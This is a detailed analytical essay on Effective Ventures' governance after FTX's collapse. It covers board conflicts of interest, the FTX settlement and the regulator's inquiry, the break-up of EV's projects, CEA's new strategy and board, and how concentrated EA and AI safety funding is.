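The April 2023 appointments drew immediate complaints. In a comment on *Updates to the Effective Ventures US board* (2023), a reader pointed out that all four American trustees worked or had worked for Open Philanthropy. Rose worked on its community-building grants, while Robinson, Ross and Beckstead were former employees. The reader called this "a conflict of interest nightmare" in a charity that was supposed to balance the interests of the whole movement. Another reader complained that many of the trustees on both boards clearly favoured work on the long-term future and none clearly favoured present-day causes such as global poverty.

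The table below counts each person once at each of three dates. MacAskill counts as project staff because he directed Forethought, a research project within EV. Ross led CEA's community health team. The February 2024 count includes Robinson because EV had not announced his departure from the board.

| | November 2022 | End of April 2023 | 1 February 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People on the two boards | 7 | 7 | 7 |
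| Employed by Open Philanthropy | 1: Zabel | 2: Zabel, Rose | 3: Zabel, Rose, Weldon |
| Employed by EV or one of its projects | 2: MacAskill, Ross | 3: MacAskill, Ross, Robinson | 2: Ross, Robinson |
| Total with either job | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Had worked with FTX's philanthropy | 2: MacAskill, Beckstead | 2: MacAskill, Beckstead | 0 |

EV therefore became independent of FTX while its boards moved closer to Open Philanthropy. This solved the problem that had paralysed the boards, but it added to a conflict of interest that mattered more for the future. Open Philanthropy supplied most of EV's money, and a trustee it employed might have to vote on whether an EV project should accept its conditions or look for other donors. Staff trustees had a different difficulty, since Ross sat on a board that supervised CEA's director while also working under that director.

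These ties don't show that anyone voted badly. EV needed people who could start at once and already knew the organisations, and one reader thought it reasonable to fill two seats quickly and search more widely later. Robinson said that trustees who understand the movement well are more likely to have friends and employers in it. He also thought the boards had begun to overdo recusals and were sometimes losing useful votes.

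The British board that took over in spring 2024 had weaker ties to the funder. Of its three members, only Rose worked at Open Philanthropy. Quirk had co-founded Wave, a mobile-money company in Africa. Gruban was a businessman and co-director of EA Germany who had publicly criticised EV's boards the year before. He had a potential conflict of interest, however, because EA Germany received £469,513 from EV in the year to June 2024 and £425,084 in the following year. If any trustee had to step aside from a decision, only two remained to make it.

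### The settlement with FTX and the regulator's inquiry

When a company goes bankrupt, the people winding it up can try to recover money it gave away shortly beforehand. EV settled with FTX's bankruptcy estate in late 2023. According to Robinson's *EV updates* (2023), the two charities paid $26,786,503, everything they had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. The British charity's share was the $4.2 million already mentioned, so the American charity paid about $22.5 million. Robinson said that the money had come either from FTX or from donors who knew about and supported this use, so EV's projects could keep raising funds without new gifts going to FTX's creditors.

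The repayment covered 90 per cent of what EV had ever received from FTX. A reader noticed in the court papers that EV kept the rest. Another reader explained that EV had received this money in 2018 and 2019, in amounts too small to be worth suing over.

EV had also hired an American law firm, Mintz, to investigate its relationship with FTX. The lawyers interviewed dozens of people, reviewed tens of thousands of messages and documents, and finished in September 2023. They found no evidence that anyone at EV had known about the fraud. Jason Halperin, the former federal prosecutor who led the work, publicly confirmed this summary and noted that witnesses at Bankman-Fried's trial had said only four people knew. EV did not publish the findings, because publication could have exposed what people had said in confidence and weakened its legal protection. The summary doesn't address Kagan's charge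 that leaders had reasons to distrust Bankman-Fried and promoted him anyway.

EV reported FTX's bankruptcy to the Charity Commission, the British regulator, as a serious incident on 19 November 2022, and the Commission opened a formal inquiry a month later. It said in *Regulator investigates charity linked to failed cryptocurrency platform* that there was no sign of wrongdoing by the trustees at that stage, but that the charity's assets could be at risk. The inquiry lasted 17 months, during which both trustees with FTX connections resigned.

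In May 2024 the Charity Commission concluded that the trustees had acted "diligently and quickly" after the collapse. They had asked the National Crime Agency for permission to deal with the FTX money, in case it was the proceeds of crime. The Commission was more critical of EV's earlier management. The charity had financial rules but did not follow them or review them regularly as its income grew, and it had no dedicated finance team until 2022. Trustees and staff had no formal training in what a conflict of interest was. The Commission also advised other charities that conflicts are more likely when a board is small.

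Effective Ventures Foundation (2024) welcomed the report as having "found no wrongdoing". That fairly describes how the trustees handled the FTX money, but it leaves out the weaknesses the regulator had listed. Robinson was more candid about them, while stressing that EV had begun its reforms before the Commission recommended anything.

### What EV changed

The new finance rules dealt with a mistake that Robinson called embarrassing. In 2022 some EV projects had spent money that the FTX Foundation had promised but not yet paid. The money never arrived, so those projects had in effect spent EV's general funds, which the trustees had not assigned to any of them. EV introduced minimum reserves and clearer limits on project spending. It was still covering shortfalls the following summer. Effective Ventures Foundation (UK)'s *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 30 June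 2023* records a transfer from general funds to cover a £1.4 million shortfall left by the Atlas Fellowship, a programme for teenagers that had already left EV.

EV also began checking the background of anyone who gave or seemed likely to give more than $50,000. It kept a list of people whose money it would not take, and at least one project decided against approaching a donor as a result. Robinson doubted that these checks would have caught Bankman-Fried. The screening service that EV used relies mainly on existing legal cases and reports of misconduct, and in early 2022 there was no case against him. Robinson thought EV would have needed expert auditors to examine FTX's accounts to find the fraud, which no charity could have expected.

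Other reforms were ordinary good practice that EV adopted late. Trustees had to declare conflicts of interest whenever they voted and update the declarations every year. Staff could report misconduct to several named people, both men and women, or write anonymously to the boards. EV hired a full-time legal team. After the British charity gave up formal control of the American one in December 2022, EV also put in writing how the two were to work together. Robinson said that most of this would have been cheaper before the crisis, because outside lawyers charge more at short notice.

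Robinson's most disputed lesson was that EA organisations undervalue professional experience compared with intelligence and commitment to the cause. He gave the example of accounting, where a clever effective altruist has little chance of improving on what a trained accountant already knows. One commenter, who had expected to agree, made a spreadsheet of EV's major problems to show that outside experts did better, but found about as many cases pointing the other way. A second commenter had tried the same exercise and found the same. Another replied that experts who arrive after a problem has developed may do badly even if hiring them earlier would have prevented it. Robinson answered that he wanted more weight on experience at the margin and accepted that it would not always outweigh the other qualities.

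The communications policy did the most harm to EV's relations with members. From November 2022, staff and trustees needed central approval for any public statement about FTX. EV loosened the rule in December and again in February 2023. MacAskill tried several times to publish an account, but EV's lawyers strongly advised against letting him. Robinson came to believe that the lawyers' advice had been too broad and that the policy "seriously worsened community sense-making". He remained unsure whether the policy had been a mistake, because it might have prevented lawsuits.

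The rule is also the clearest example of how sharing a legal entity affected the projects. CEA had a strong interest in explaining itself to members. The Centre for the Governance of AI, or a fellowship for teenagers, had almost nothing to gain from discussing FTX publicly, but a lawsuit over a careless sentence could have cost all the projects money. EV chose a policy cautious enough for the projects with the least reason to speak and applied it to everyone.

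### The call for a public investigation

Kagan wanted an outside investigation into the whole movement's relationship with FTX, with published results. She considered the Mintz inquiry too narrow because it dealt mainly with EV's legal exposure. She also wanted somebody to settle who, if anyone, led EA and what they were responsible for. Robinson replied beneath her post that he was taking a planned six-week break and would respond when he could do so properly. In July another member took up her demand in *We need an independent investigation into how EA leadership has handled SBF and FTX* (2024).

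Robinson answered in October that he did not expect such an investigation to work. People with new information would want confidentiality, but members would trust the findings only if they could see the evidence. An investigator from EV or CEA would not be credible, and he thought an outsider would struggle to understand the community. The Mintz investigation and related work had already cost more than $750,000 in legal fees.

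Public inquiries routinely handle the tension between confidentiality and publication by publishing their conclusions and withholding names. Robinson was also running CEA and EV's American charity, two of the organisations an investigator would have examined, so readers had reason to want someone else to make the decision.

Some opponents thought an investigation would be dull. One argued that rumours are a poor way of catching fraud, so it mattered little who had heard which rumour about Bankman-Fried. Oliver Habryka replied that he wanted an investigation for exactly that reason. He thought EA's leaders were still relying on rumours to warn them about bad actors, and that a careful case study might persuade them to build something better. Another reader objected to the word "rumour", because former colleagues of Bankman-Fried had reported specific acts of dishonesty they had witnessed.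 Those reports are the best reason for an inquiry, because they were grounds for not making him the movement's most celebrated donor, even if nobody could detect the fraud.

### The projects leave

The boards decided in November 2023 to turn every project into an independent organisation, and told members the next month. MacAskill had predicted in June that only about half the projects would leave. *EV updates* presented the break-up as a step to "decentralize the effective altruism ecosystem", and estimated that it would take one or two years. Some readers suspected that the Charity Commission had forced the decision, but Rob Gledhill, who became head of the British charity in January 2024, said that the Commission had neither encouraged nor prompted it.

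Robinson later said that Effective Ventures broke up because most projects wanted to leave, they had different needs and attitudes to risk, and a charity that holds a lot of money and does many things attracts more lawsuits. He added in a footnote that decentralisation was not good in itself. His test was whether projects gained from being together, and he thought Longview Philanthropy and the Centre for the Governance of AI had very little to gain.

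One reader asked why EV could not own its projects as separate subsidiaries, as Alphabet owns Google. The answer was that a parent company is not liable for its subsidiaries' debts only if they are run as truly separate businesses. Projects that independent would no longer have gained much from EV's shared management, which was their reason for joining.

| Project | What happened to it |
|---|---|
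| Longview Philanthropy | Left on 1 February 2024 |
| Giving What We Can | Left in 2024 |
| Centre for the Governance of AI | Left on 15 November 2024 |
| Forethought | Left on 28 February 2025 |
| 80,000 Hours | Left on 31 March 2025 |
| Non-Trivial, which runs a fellowship for teenagers | Left on 11 April 2025 |
| EA Funds | Merged with CEA from 1 July 2025 |
| Wytham Abbey | Closed; EV sold the house in November 2025 |
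| CEA | Still part of EV in early 2026 |

CEA announced in January 2024 that it would leave, so that it could have its own operations staff and a board suited to its needs. CEA's *Building sustainable momentum* (2026) reported that it was still part of EV and that leaving had taken longer than planned. Robinson became CEA's chief executive in February 2024 but remained head of EV's American charity, because a long search had produced no suitable successor. He was therefore running both the organisation that wanted to leave and one of the two that had to agree the terms. He said that he would recuse himself from decisions about CEA's departure where appropriate.

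By then EV was much smaller. The British charity took in £61.2 million in donations and grants in the year to June 2023, £30.5 million the next year and £11.2 million the year after that. Effective Ventures Foundation (UK)'s *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 30 June 2025* (2025) shows that its average number of staff fell from 109 to 68 that year. It held £17.8 million at the end of June 2025, of which £6 million was the value of Wytham Abbey and most of the rest was reserved for CEA and for grants by EA Funds. The trustees, who signed the accounts in January 2026, expected the remaining departures to happen within a year and the charity to close in 2026 or later.

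### Who should choose the new boards

When EV announced its new trustees in February 2024, a reader regretted that two men and a woman were replacing three women. Quirk replied that he too would have liked a better balance, but the outgoing trustees could not leave until EV found replacements. He added that diversity in leadership would soon depend much more on the projects than on EV, since the projects were becoming independent.

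Another reader thought this gave away too much. EV still owned everything the projects used, including their money and names, and could refuse to hand it over until satisfied with how a new organisation would be governed. If a director and staff pick the trustees who are supposed to supervise them, they will prefer people who agree with them. The reader suggested an independent nominations panel or, for Giving What We Can, an advisory election among people who had signed its pledge.

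The same reader proposed default conditions for new boards. A board would have at least five members, except perhaps in the smallest organisations, and no more than two fifths of them could come from a single circle of influence, such as people connected with Open Philanthropy. It could not be all male, all white, all American or all British. A project that wanted an exception would have to justify it. EV's own boards would not have met these conditions, since all four American trustees in April 2023 had worked for Open Philanthropy and the British board of 2024 had only three members.

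Members also argued about the conditions on race and sex. One called them discriminatory and probably illegal under American employment law. The proposer answered that EV would be giving assets to new charities, not hiring anyone, and that a board of seven white men would be some evidence of a poor search. The limit on any one circle of influence received less attention, although it was the condition most relevant to decentralisation and did not raise the same legal problem.

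A reader of *EV updates* had earlier suggested that nobody should hold a leadership or board position in more than one EA organisation. Finding enough people would have been difficult. Another reader estimated in reply that a small organisation needs five trustees and a large one nine to eleven, or several hundred across the movement. Even at five each, the 11 projects listed on EV's website would have needed 55 trustees. EV had taken 16 months to find Robinson, Rose, Quirk, Weldon, Winchell and Gruban.

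A limit on shared trustees would therefore have forced the new organisations to recruit outside the movement, which *Doing EA Better* had already recommended. Robinson's account of the break-up praises the closer attention a project can get from its own board, but mentions no conditions on who could sit on it. EV had more power to shape the new boards than anyone is likely to have again, and it seems to have left the choice of members largely to the projects.

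### Separate charities, the same funder

The break-up spread some decisions over more people. 80,000 Hours and the Centre for the Governance of AI can now decide for themselves which donors to accept, what to say in public and how much legal risk to take. If one former Effective Ventures project has a scandal, the others don't have to stop speaking publicly or set money aside. This is a substantial gain especially for AI safety groups, some of which work with governments and don't need the EA name.

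The break-up had much less effect on funding, because leaving EV did not in itself bring any project a new donor. In its 2023 accounts, the British charity warned that it depended on Open Philanthropy for most of its funding, and said it expected "ample warning" if the foundation stopped supporting a project. It repeated the warning in its 2025 accounts, after most of the projects had left.

Wytham Abbey shows how the two kinds of control interact. EV's trustees owned the house and made the formal decision to sell it. Civil Society's *Historic manor house sold by crypto-backed charity for under £6m* reported that they did so because the project "did not meet the funding bar of our major funders". Open Philanthropy had paid for the house in 2022, but once EV's major funders would not pay to run it, the board had little choice. A separate board for Wytham Abbey would have faced the same running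 costs. EV's board first asked for the original price, then cut it heavily on expert advice, wrote off £8.6 million and accepted £5.95 million.

Independent trustees can refuse a project that Open Philanthropy would fund, but they need another donor to do anything expensive that it won't fund. The break-up therefore gave more people the power to reject projects without much changing how many could approve a large budget. This was useful after a crisis in which two trustees had close ties to the donor involved, though it did little for founders whose plans the main funder disliked.

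The new organisations also drew on the same small group of people as the old one. Weldon went from Open Philanthropy's staff to EV's American board and then to a senior job at CEA. Robinson had moved from Open Philanthropy to EV and then to CEA. Each move made sense, since they knew the work and few others wanted to do it.

The break-up may even have left new projects worse off. EV had let founders start work without first setting up their own charity, and BlueDot Impact, which runs online courses, mostly on AI safety, had joined in this way. EV stopped taking new projects when it decided to close. Robinson acknowledged that there was still real demand for a host and that small organisations would find it hardest to run their own operations. He hoped somebody would set up a better host. A reader had already outlined a possible model, a charity that only hosted projects, with a board that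 would check the accounts and keep the administration running but had no ambition to lead the movement.

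## The Centre for Effective Altruism as a separate organisation

CEA was the EV project that mattered most to members, and it was the last to leave. In 2023 it had only an interim head, and the people looking for a permanent one were open to changing its direction.

### The search for a chief executive

EV's boards gave the search to a committee of three: Claire Zabel, who worked at Open Philanthropy and sat on EV's British board; Max Dalton, who had previously run CEA; and Michelle Hutchinson, who worked at 80,000 Hours. In *Suggest candidates for CEA's next Executive Director*, they asked members for names, but members had no say in the choice. They wrote that a finalist would ideally do work trials, meet CEA's staff and others who depended on it, and get enough time and information to start forming a vision for the organisation.

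One possible direction was for CEA to work mainly on AI. In March 2023 Alexander Berger of Open Philanthropy formed a group of eight to discuss whether the movement should recruit people through particular causes instead of under EA's name. The group included Zabel, Dalton, MacAskill and Nicole Ross of CEA. It met only twice and made no decisions, but its members agreed that CEA should replace one of its three yearly conferences with one about AI or existential risk. Three of the eight leaned towards CEA running only conferences on specific causes. One reader asked why a funder, rather than CEA, was leading a discussion about the movement's future. Another complained that many of the group were current or former trustees and executives of EV, which its regulator was then investigating.

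The boards announced on 28 December 2023 that they had chosen Zachary Robinson as CEO. According to Effective Ventures' *Zach Robinson will be CEA’s next CEO*, the committee had considered hundreds of people and used dozens of blinded work tests, in which the markers don't know whose work they are reading. The boards accepted its recommendation unanimously.

The tests are good evidence that the committee looked beyond its own friends. Even so, it chose Robinson, a former chief of staff of Open Philanthropy who ran EV's American charity and sat on one of the two boards making the appointment. The trustees said they could vouch for him because they had worked with him. Appointing someone familiar lowers the risk of a bad appointment, but it also keeps the top jobs within the same small group. Robinson took over in February 2024 and kept his job at the American charity.

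### The reform project of 2023

While the search went on, a small team was sorting through the reforms that members had proposed since FTX collapsed. Julia Wise, who worked on CEA's community health team, started the project in April 2023 with Ozzie Gooen, president of the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute. Wise and Gooen said in *Seeking expertise to improve EA organizations* (2023) that they would recommend the most promising ideas to organisations. They did not intend to examine what had happened with FTX.

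Sam Donald, a strategy fellow at Open Philanthropy, joined them, so two of the three worked for organisations that the reformers most wanted to change. Those two knew how the organisations operated, but they were badly placed to recommend breaking up their own employers. By June the group had stopped calling itself a task force, a name that had given some readers the wrong impression, according to *Update on project on reforms at EA organizations* (2023).

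Wise interviewed about 20 people in six countries, including current and former heads of EA organisations, people who had served on boards outside EA, and specialists in subjects such as whistleblowing. She also read and catalogued nearly everything members had written on the Forum about reform over the previous year. About a dozen other people gave advice, as Wise, Gooen and Donald (2023) reported in *Project on organizational reforms in EA* that November.

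The team published advice for boards, guidance on conflict-of-interest policies for grantmakers, and a resource on whistleblowing and other ways to raise a concern. The collection, *2023 project on reforms in EA*, also includes accounts from staff whose leaders had gone badly wrong. Cremer's proposals had covered both whistleblowing and grantmakers' conflicts of interest. Her more radical proposals, such as making grant decisions collectively, would have required donors to give up power, which advice to boards could not achieve.

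The project's effect on organisations is hard to trace, because the team had no authority over them and they did not have to report whether they had followed its advice. EV tightened its rules in the same areas, but it was under pressure to do so from FTX's bankruptcy, a regulator's inquiry and its own lawyers, so its reforms are weak evidence that the project persuaded anyone.

The team left its bigger ideas to whoever wanted to take them up. Its rough list of further projects included a chief operating officer for EA as a whole, who would improve management across organisations, and a project to watch for risks that several organisations shared. MacAskill had suggested something like the risk project that June. Every idea on the list interested at least one of the team's three members, but not necessarily the others.

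A later case at CEA involved a problem the team had studied, how staff can raise a complaint that their managers have failed to deal with. *CEA's response to sexual harassment* (Fran, February 2026) described sexual harassment at CEA that involved a document a colleague had written and circulated. The case led to two independent legal reviews and a settlement. According to comments beneath the post, the investigator who heard the appeal found that managers had failed to recognise the harassment and had not taken reasonable steps to prevent it, but found no evidence that they had knowingly ignored it. Robinson apologised publicly and wrote that Fran had deserved better. CEA employs the team that handles complaints about conduct across the movement, so a failure with its own staff could also discourage members of the movement from going to that team.

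### What members wanted at the end of 2023

Rethink Priorities surveyed 398 members between 11 December 2023 and 3 January 2024, as EV was announcing the new chief executive. It emailed people who had agreed to further contact after its previous survey and invited readers of the Forum. Respondents recruited by email were more satisfied on average, so the overall result depends partly on the share who came from each source.

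Average satisfaction with the community was 6.77 out of 10, down from 6.99 in late 2022, shortly after FTX collapsed. The fall was small, with an interval of 0.05 to 0.41 points. Among people the researchers could match across both surveys, satisfaction fell by 0.41 points, though the interval ranged from almost zero to 0.86.

Respondents recalled being less satisfied just after the collapse than they were a year later. But the matched respondents remembered an average of 6.9, while their average rating at the time had been 7.4. They may have misremembered, or they may have been thinking of early 2023, when more of the scandal had come out. The researchers found the second explanation plausible. If it is right, satisfaction fell further and then partly recovered.

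Three quarters of the respondents gave reasons for being dissatisfied. Of these, 22 per cent named the choice of causes as a very important reason, 20 per cent named leadership, which covered poor decisions, lack of accountability and centralised power, and 13 per cent named FTX. Most respondents trusted CEA, but clearly less than they trusted Open Philanthropy or 80,000 Hours, and trust in CEA had fallen since December 2022.

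| Statement | Agreed | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| EA currently has a vacuum of leadership | 41% | 22% |
| The EA community should change more than it already has as a result of the FTX collapse | 46% | 26% |

Reformers could cite the second row, and people who wanted a stronger centre could cite the first, though neither figure is a majority. The two groups probably overlapped, because people who had pulled back from EA in some way were more likely to want further change and to agree strongly that there was a leadership vacuum. The figures don't prove any overlap, since they add up to only 87 per cent. One of the researchers put little weight on the leadership question because it was somewhat leading and people who were unhappy in general may have been readier to agree with it.

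A member could still consistently hold both views. Someone who thought nobody had answered for the movement's ties to Bankman-Fried could want a leader who explained decisions and took the blame for bad ones, and also want rules that stopped a few people from controlling the money. In CEA's survey that summer, the heads of organisations had also leaned towards seeing a leadership vacuum, but they were less likely to count their own influence as part of the problem.

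The second question also did not specify what kind of change. Respondents who agreed might have wanted elections, better checks on donors, or less work on AI. The 46 per cent figure therefore suggests that many respondents thought more needed to change after FTX, but it does not measure support for decentralisation.

The later evidence about members' mood is weaker. In early 2026 CEA reported that morale was much higher than in 2023 and 2024, but called this anecdotal and based it partly on how many people wanted to work with it on publicity. It also cited research from early 2025 in which members of the public who had heard of EA mostly viewed it favourably, but they have no particular reason to know or care how CEA chooses its board.

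### CEA's move to stewardship

Robinson gave his view of the role of the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) in an opening talk at EA Global in London, which CEA published as *Three journeys for effective altruism* (2024). People kept asking him whether CEA planned to lead the movement. He answered that its relationship to EA was "one of stewardship", and that nobody controlled EA or could, even if they wanted to. CEA had already disclaimed control in 2023.

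In August 2024 the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) committed to a "principles-first" approach, meaning that it would put promoting effective altruism's way of choosing between problems ahead of promoting any particular problem. This ruled out becoming an AI organisation. In the comments on *CEA will continue to take a principles-first approach to EA*, one member responded to the idea that members were CEA's team and not its customers by arguing that a team cannot contribute well without knowing the reasons for the main decisions. The member added that a movement that demands openness from the charities it evaluates should practise it too.

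In March 2025, the Centre for Effective Altruism released its full strategy, which said it would remain a single organisation and keep its name. MacAskill had suggested in 2023 that it might split up or change its name. The Centre also said it would take "greater responsibility for stewardship of the EA community", which it called a significant change from its previous focus on infrastructure and support. For 2025 and 2026, it aimed to grow the movement, improve EA's reputation, find more donors for EA as a whole and strengthen its own organisation.

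CEA argued that some jobs benefit everyone in the movement but are nobody's responsibility. An animal charity gains if journalists think well of EA, but it has little reason to pay for a press office that mostly helps others. The same is true of finding new donors. MacAskill had complained that members wrongly assumed someone was doing such work, and CEA was now offering to do it. It wanted its staff to feel a "heroic responsibility" for making sure important things happened, whether CEA did them itself or helped others do them.

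In its strategy, CEA distinguished stewardship from ownership. It said it did not want to be the only leader, could not make decisions that others had to follow, and would welcome competing forums and conferences. But it also said it existed "to serve the world, not the EA community", and would accept friction with members and take over others' work if it thought it could do better. The distinction might be little reassurance to a small group running a course or conference if CEA decided to use its staff and money to run a better one.

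CEA interviewed "key stakeholders", discussed growth before and at the Meta Coordination Forum, and reported a consensus that faster growth would be good. Officially, that closed meeting makes no decisions, but CEA used the attendees' agreement to support a two-year plan for the whole movement. Robinson also heard from many people outside the forum, through more than 200 one-to-one meetings and visits to over half a dozen countries, but he decided how to act on what they told him.

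CEA had the means to do more, having grown from 34 staff at the start of 2024 to 42 at the end of that year and 66 at the end of 2025. Its spending rose much less, by 7 per cent in 2025, to $21.8 million. An earlier CEA job advertisement, *Recruiting Specialist*, called the organisation "arguably the largest and primary organisation working on meta-level effective altruism".

The number of people using CEA's programmes grew by 20 to 25 per cent in 2025 at each level of involvement, exceeding the target of 7.5 to 10 per cent. The communications team was supposed to grow from one person to seven but reached only three. CEA found that working with public spokespeople took more coordination than it could manage, so it limited this work. MacAskill had hoped for more public figures, but CEA had not yet done much to bring this about. For 2026 CEA aimed for growth of 10 to 15 per cent, deliberately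 less than in 2025, so that it could prepare for faster growth from 2027.

The Forum lost staff under the same strategy. Sarah Cheng ran it until mid-2026, when she left for 80,000 Hours. In *Moving on from the EA Forum*, Cheng (2026) estimated that CEA had cut its staffing from the equivalent of about five full-time employees to about two in 2025 and a little over one and a half in 2026. Engagement stopped falling despite the cuts. Cheng was proud of meeting the growth targets, but she thought growth was the wrong goal for the Forum and that the team had come uncomfortably close to pursuing metrics for their own sake. She would have preferred a smaller and healthier site.

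Cheng's account complicates the idea that CEA was increasing its control. CEA was putting less effort into running the Forum, where members had done most of their public arguing with leaders. But Cheng also wanted firmer management, because she no longer trusted the community to correct itself, and she thought most of the Forum's value came from a small group of strong writers. She may well be right about the quality of the site, but members who wanted to use the Forum to hold leaders to account would have reason to watch how CEA picked that group.

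### The merger with EA Funds

CEA also took over other bodies, most importantly EA Funds, which collects donations and pays them out through separate funds for animals, global health, the movement's infrastructure and the long-term future. EA Funds started in 2017 and moved more than $35 million in 2022. It had been part of CEA until 2020, when it became a separate project within EV.

| What CEA took on | Where it was before | When |
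|---|---|---|
| EA Funds | A separate EV project | 1 July 2025 |
| Trajan House, an office building in Oxford | A separate EV project | August 2025 |
| Nine administrative staff | EV Ops | During 2025 |

Thirteen of the 38 people who joined CEA in 2025 came from EV Ops or EA Funds. CEA grew by a net 24 people that year, so more than half of its growth came from staff who already worked within EV. CEA, the largest project EV hosted, took over parts of the charity as it closed.

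EA Funds, by contrast, could have left EV on its own. In *EA Funds and CEA are merging* (calebp, Robinson and Howie, 2025), the heads of the two projects said that merging was the best way to pursue a shared goal, and that EA Funds suited the stewardship strategy. CEA wanted to attract new donors to EA, and EA Funds already had a way to take and spend their money. The Animal Welfare Fund, which had a full-time head, raised $9.9 million in 2025, almost as much as in the previous three years together. CEA presented it as a model for the other funds, which were only being kept running until CEA could hire people to lead them.

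If the plan works, more of EA's money will come from people other than Moskovitz and Tuna, and a larger share of it will pass through one organisation. Relying less on those two donors would decentralise EA in a way that no reform of CEA's own constitution could, but routing more money through one organisation is a real drawback. A member can now attend CEA's conference, post on CEA's Forum, take a complaint to CEA's community health team and apply to CEA for a grant. Catherine Low, one of the team's community liaisons, also advises EA Funds. That is useful if an applicant has a history of mistreating people, but a nervous applicant may hesitate to criticise CEA, even if nobody there would hold it against them.

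On balance, CEA recentralised the movement's shared services between 2024 and 2026, mostly in the open and for defensible reasons. It did not gain authority over other organisations. 80,000 Hours and Giving What We Can left EV and make their own plans, which CEA cannot overrule. CEA's influence comes from running services that members find hard to do without. Michael Plant had this situation in mind when he argued for a society whose members elect its leaders. CEA's strategy strengthened his argument by making CEA responsible for more. In it, CEA promised to keep asking members for their views but did not propose giving them a vote.

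### The new board

The Centre for Effective Altruism announced on 18 January 2024 that it would leave EV. It expected to take 12 to 24 months to set up legal entities, hire administrators and transfer visas and intellectual property. It later aimed to leave together with EA Funds on 1 July 2025, but both were still part of EV after that date, and the next target was early to mid-2026.

By then CEA was EV's last project, and a reader asked why it was still leaving. CEA replied that EV's structure required two chief executives, one in Britain and one in America, while the new structure would need only one. This is a sensible administrative reason, but it has little to do with the aim of decentralising EA that EV had announced in 2023.

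The move appears to have gone through during 2026. In late November Centre for Effective Altruism's *Meet the team* listed a board for CEA itself, and several biographies described work for EV, or on the spin-out, as a previous job. The board has three members:

- Stien van der Ploeg, the chair, is executive director of Animal Charity Evaluators, which recommends animal charities to donors.
- Jacob Eliosoff is a computer programmer who has worked in finance and cryptocurrency. He has served on the boards of EA's New York group, an animal charity called The Humane League, and a shared office for people in AI safety.
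- Andrés Jiménez Zorrilla worked in private equity and then co-founded the Shrimp Welfare Project. He is a trustee of Ambitious Impact, which helps people start charities, and now works on the transition to a world with superintelligent AI.

None of the three biographies mentions a job at Open Philanthropy, EV or CEA. In February 2024, five of the seven people on EV's boards had worked for one of them, so Robinson now answers to people who are more independent of the main funder and of his own staff. Their independence from the funder is limited, because Open Philanthropy has also been a major funder of animal charities.

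All three have helped to run animal charities, whereas hardly any of the named guests at the closed meeting of 2023 worked mainly on animals. Their experience may make CEA less likely to drift into working only on AI. It is still narrow for a body that also serves people who care about poverty and pandemics, and nobody on the board has a background mainly in global health.

CEA's biographies of the three do not state who chose them or how long they will serve. The board is no larger than EV's British board was in 2024, and smaller than the minimum of five that a reader had proposed for former EV projects.

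## Attempts to spread out control of grant money

CEA's new board can overrule its chief executive, but it can't make anyone fund its decisions. Most of the movement's money still came from one couple. Reformers who wanted to change this had two aims, and a reform could achieve either one without the other. The first was to find more donors, which would protect organisations if one donor failed, as FTX had. The second was to have more people choose grants, so that it was less likely that one team's blind spots would determine which projects could exist.

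### Movement-building money

MacAskill's estimate that Open Philanthropy supplied about 70 per cent of movement-building money became the usual figure in 2023. According to a footnote in *Decision-making and decentralisation in EA*, he took it from a chart of known funding between 2012 and 2023 and excluded the Future Fund, which no longer existed. The figure was therefore an average over more than a decade, and Open Philanthropy's share in 2023 alone could have been different. The chart's compiler had called the data preliminary and later added $45 million of missing funding. In the revised data, Open Philanthropy, including money it gave through EA Funds, supplied 63 per cent of about $290 million, and the Future Fund supplied 15 per cent.

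The largest funder's share doesn't show how the rest of the money is divided. Economists studying markets use a measure that does, and it works for donors too. Square each funder's share, add up the squares, and divide one by the total:

N = 1 / (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²)

The result, N, is the effective number of funders. For ten equal funders, N is 10. If one funder provides 70 per cent of the money and six provide 5 per cent each, N is 1 / (0.49 + 0.015), or about 2.0, so that field of seven funders is about as concentrated as one with two equal funders.

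In the revised data, the effective number of donors is about 2.3 with the Future Fund and 1.7 or 1.8 without it, depending on how small donors are counted. Excluding the Future Fund raises Open Philanthropy's share from 63 to 74 per cent, although the amount Open Philanthropy gave is unchanged. The actual change between 2022 and 2023 was probably sharper, because the Future Fund made all its grants within one year and the data average them over twelve years.

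The Centre for Exploratory Altruism Research, a group that studies which causes deserve money, reached a similar result with a broader definition that included research on choosing causes and charities. It counted $419 million from 2021 to 2023, of which Open Philanthropy gave $299 million, or 71 per cent. It left out FTX because the bankruptcy estate was reclaiming grants, which made them more like loans. Its figures give an effective number of funders of about 1.9. This overstates how widely funding was spread, since the next two largest funders, GiveWell and EA Funds, both received money from Open Philanthropy. The total rose from $109 million in 2021 to $193 million in 2022, then fell to $117 million in 2023, mostly because of changes in Open Philanthropy's spending.

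The figures for 2025 and 2026 are amounts rather than shares of total funding. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) was still the largest single funder of meta charities, according to *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026* (2026). The budget of its programme for careers advice and for groups that encourage effective donations grew from about $10 million a year to about $30 million in 2026. This is only part of the total, because Coefficient also funds much other movement-building through its work on catastrophic risks. But there is no sign that other donors to this kind of work increased their giving as fast, and funding for it may well be more concentrated than it was in 2023.

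Giving to the causes themselves is less concentrated. *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem* (Moore and Hoeijmakers, 2025) estimates that all effective giving in 2024 came to about $1.2 billion, roughly half of it from Open Philanthropy. That total includes money for bed nets and vaccines as well as for the movement's conferences and student groups.

All such totals depend on grant databases that funders fill in late or incompletely. *Historical EA funding data 2025 update* (2025) first reported a steady decline in EA grants after FTX, then withdrew the conclusion when readers supplied more data. One reader pointed out that Open Philanthropy's public list might be missing as much as half of its 2025 spending on catastrophic risks.

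### AI safety money

The data for AI safety are better. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists what the main funders gave in 2025 and expected to give in 2026, as of 1 November. Manifund is a grantmaking website and appears in its own list. The shares and effective numbers below are calculated from its figures.

| Funder | 2025, $ million | Share | 2026 (expected), $ million | Share |
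|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 72% | 1,000 | 54% |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 0% | 250 | 13% |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 11% | 200 | 11% |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 5% | 100 | 5% |
| Astralis Foundation | Not listed | | 100 | 5% |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 6% | 64 | 3% |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 0% | 45 | 2% |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 3% | 40 | 2% |
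| Smaller funders | 17 | 3% | 53 | 3% |
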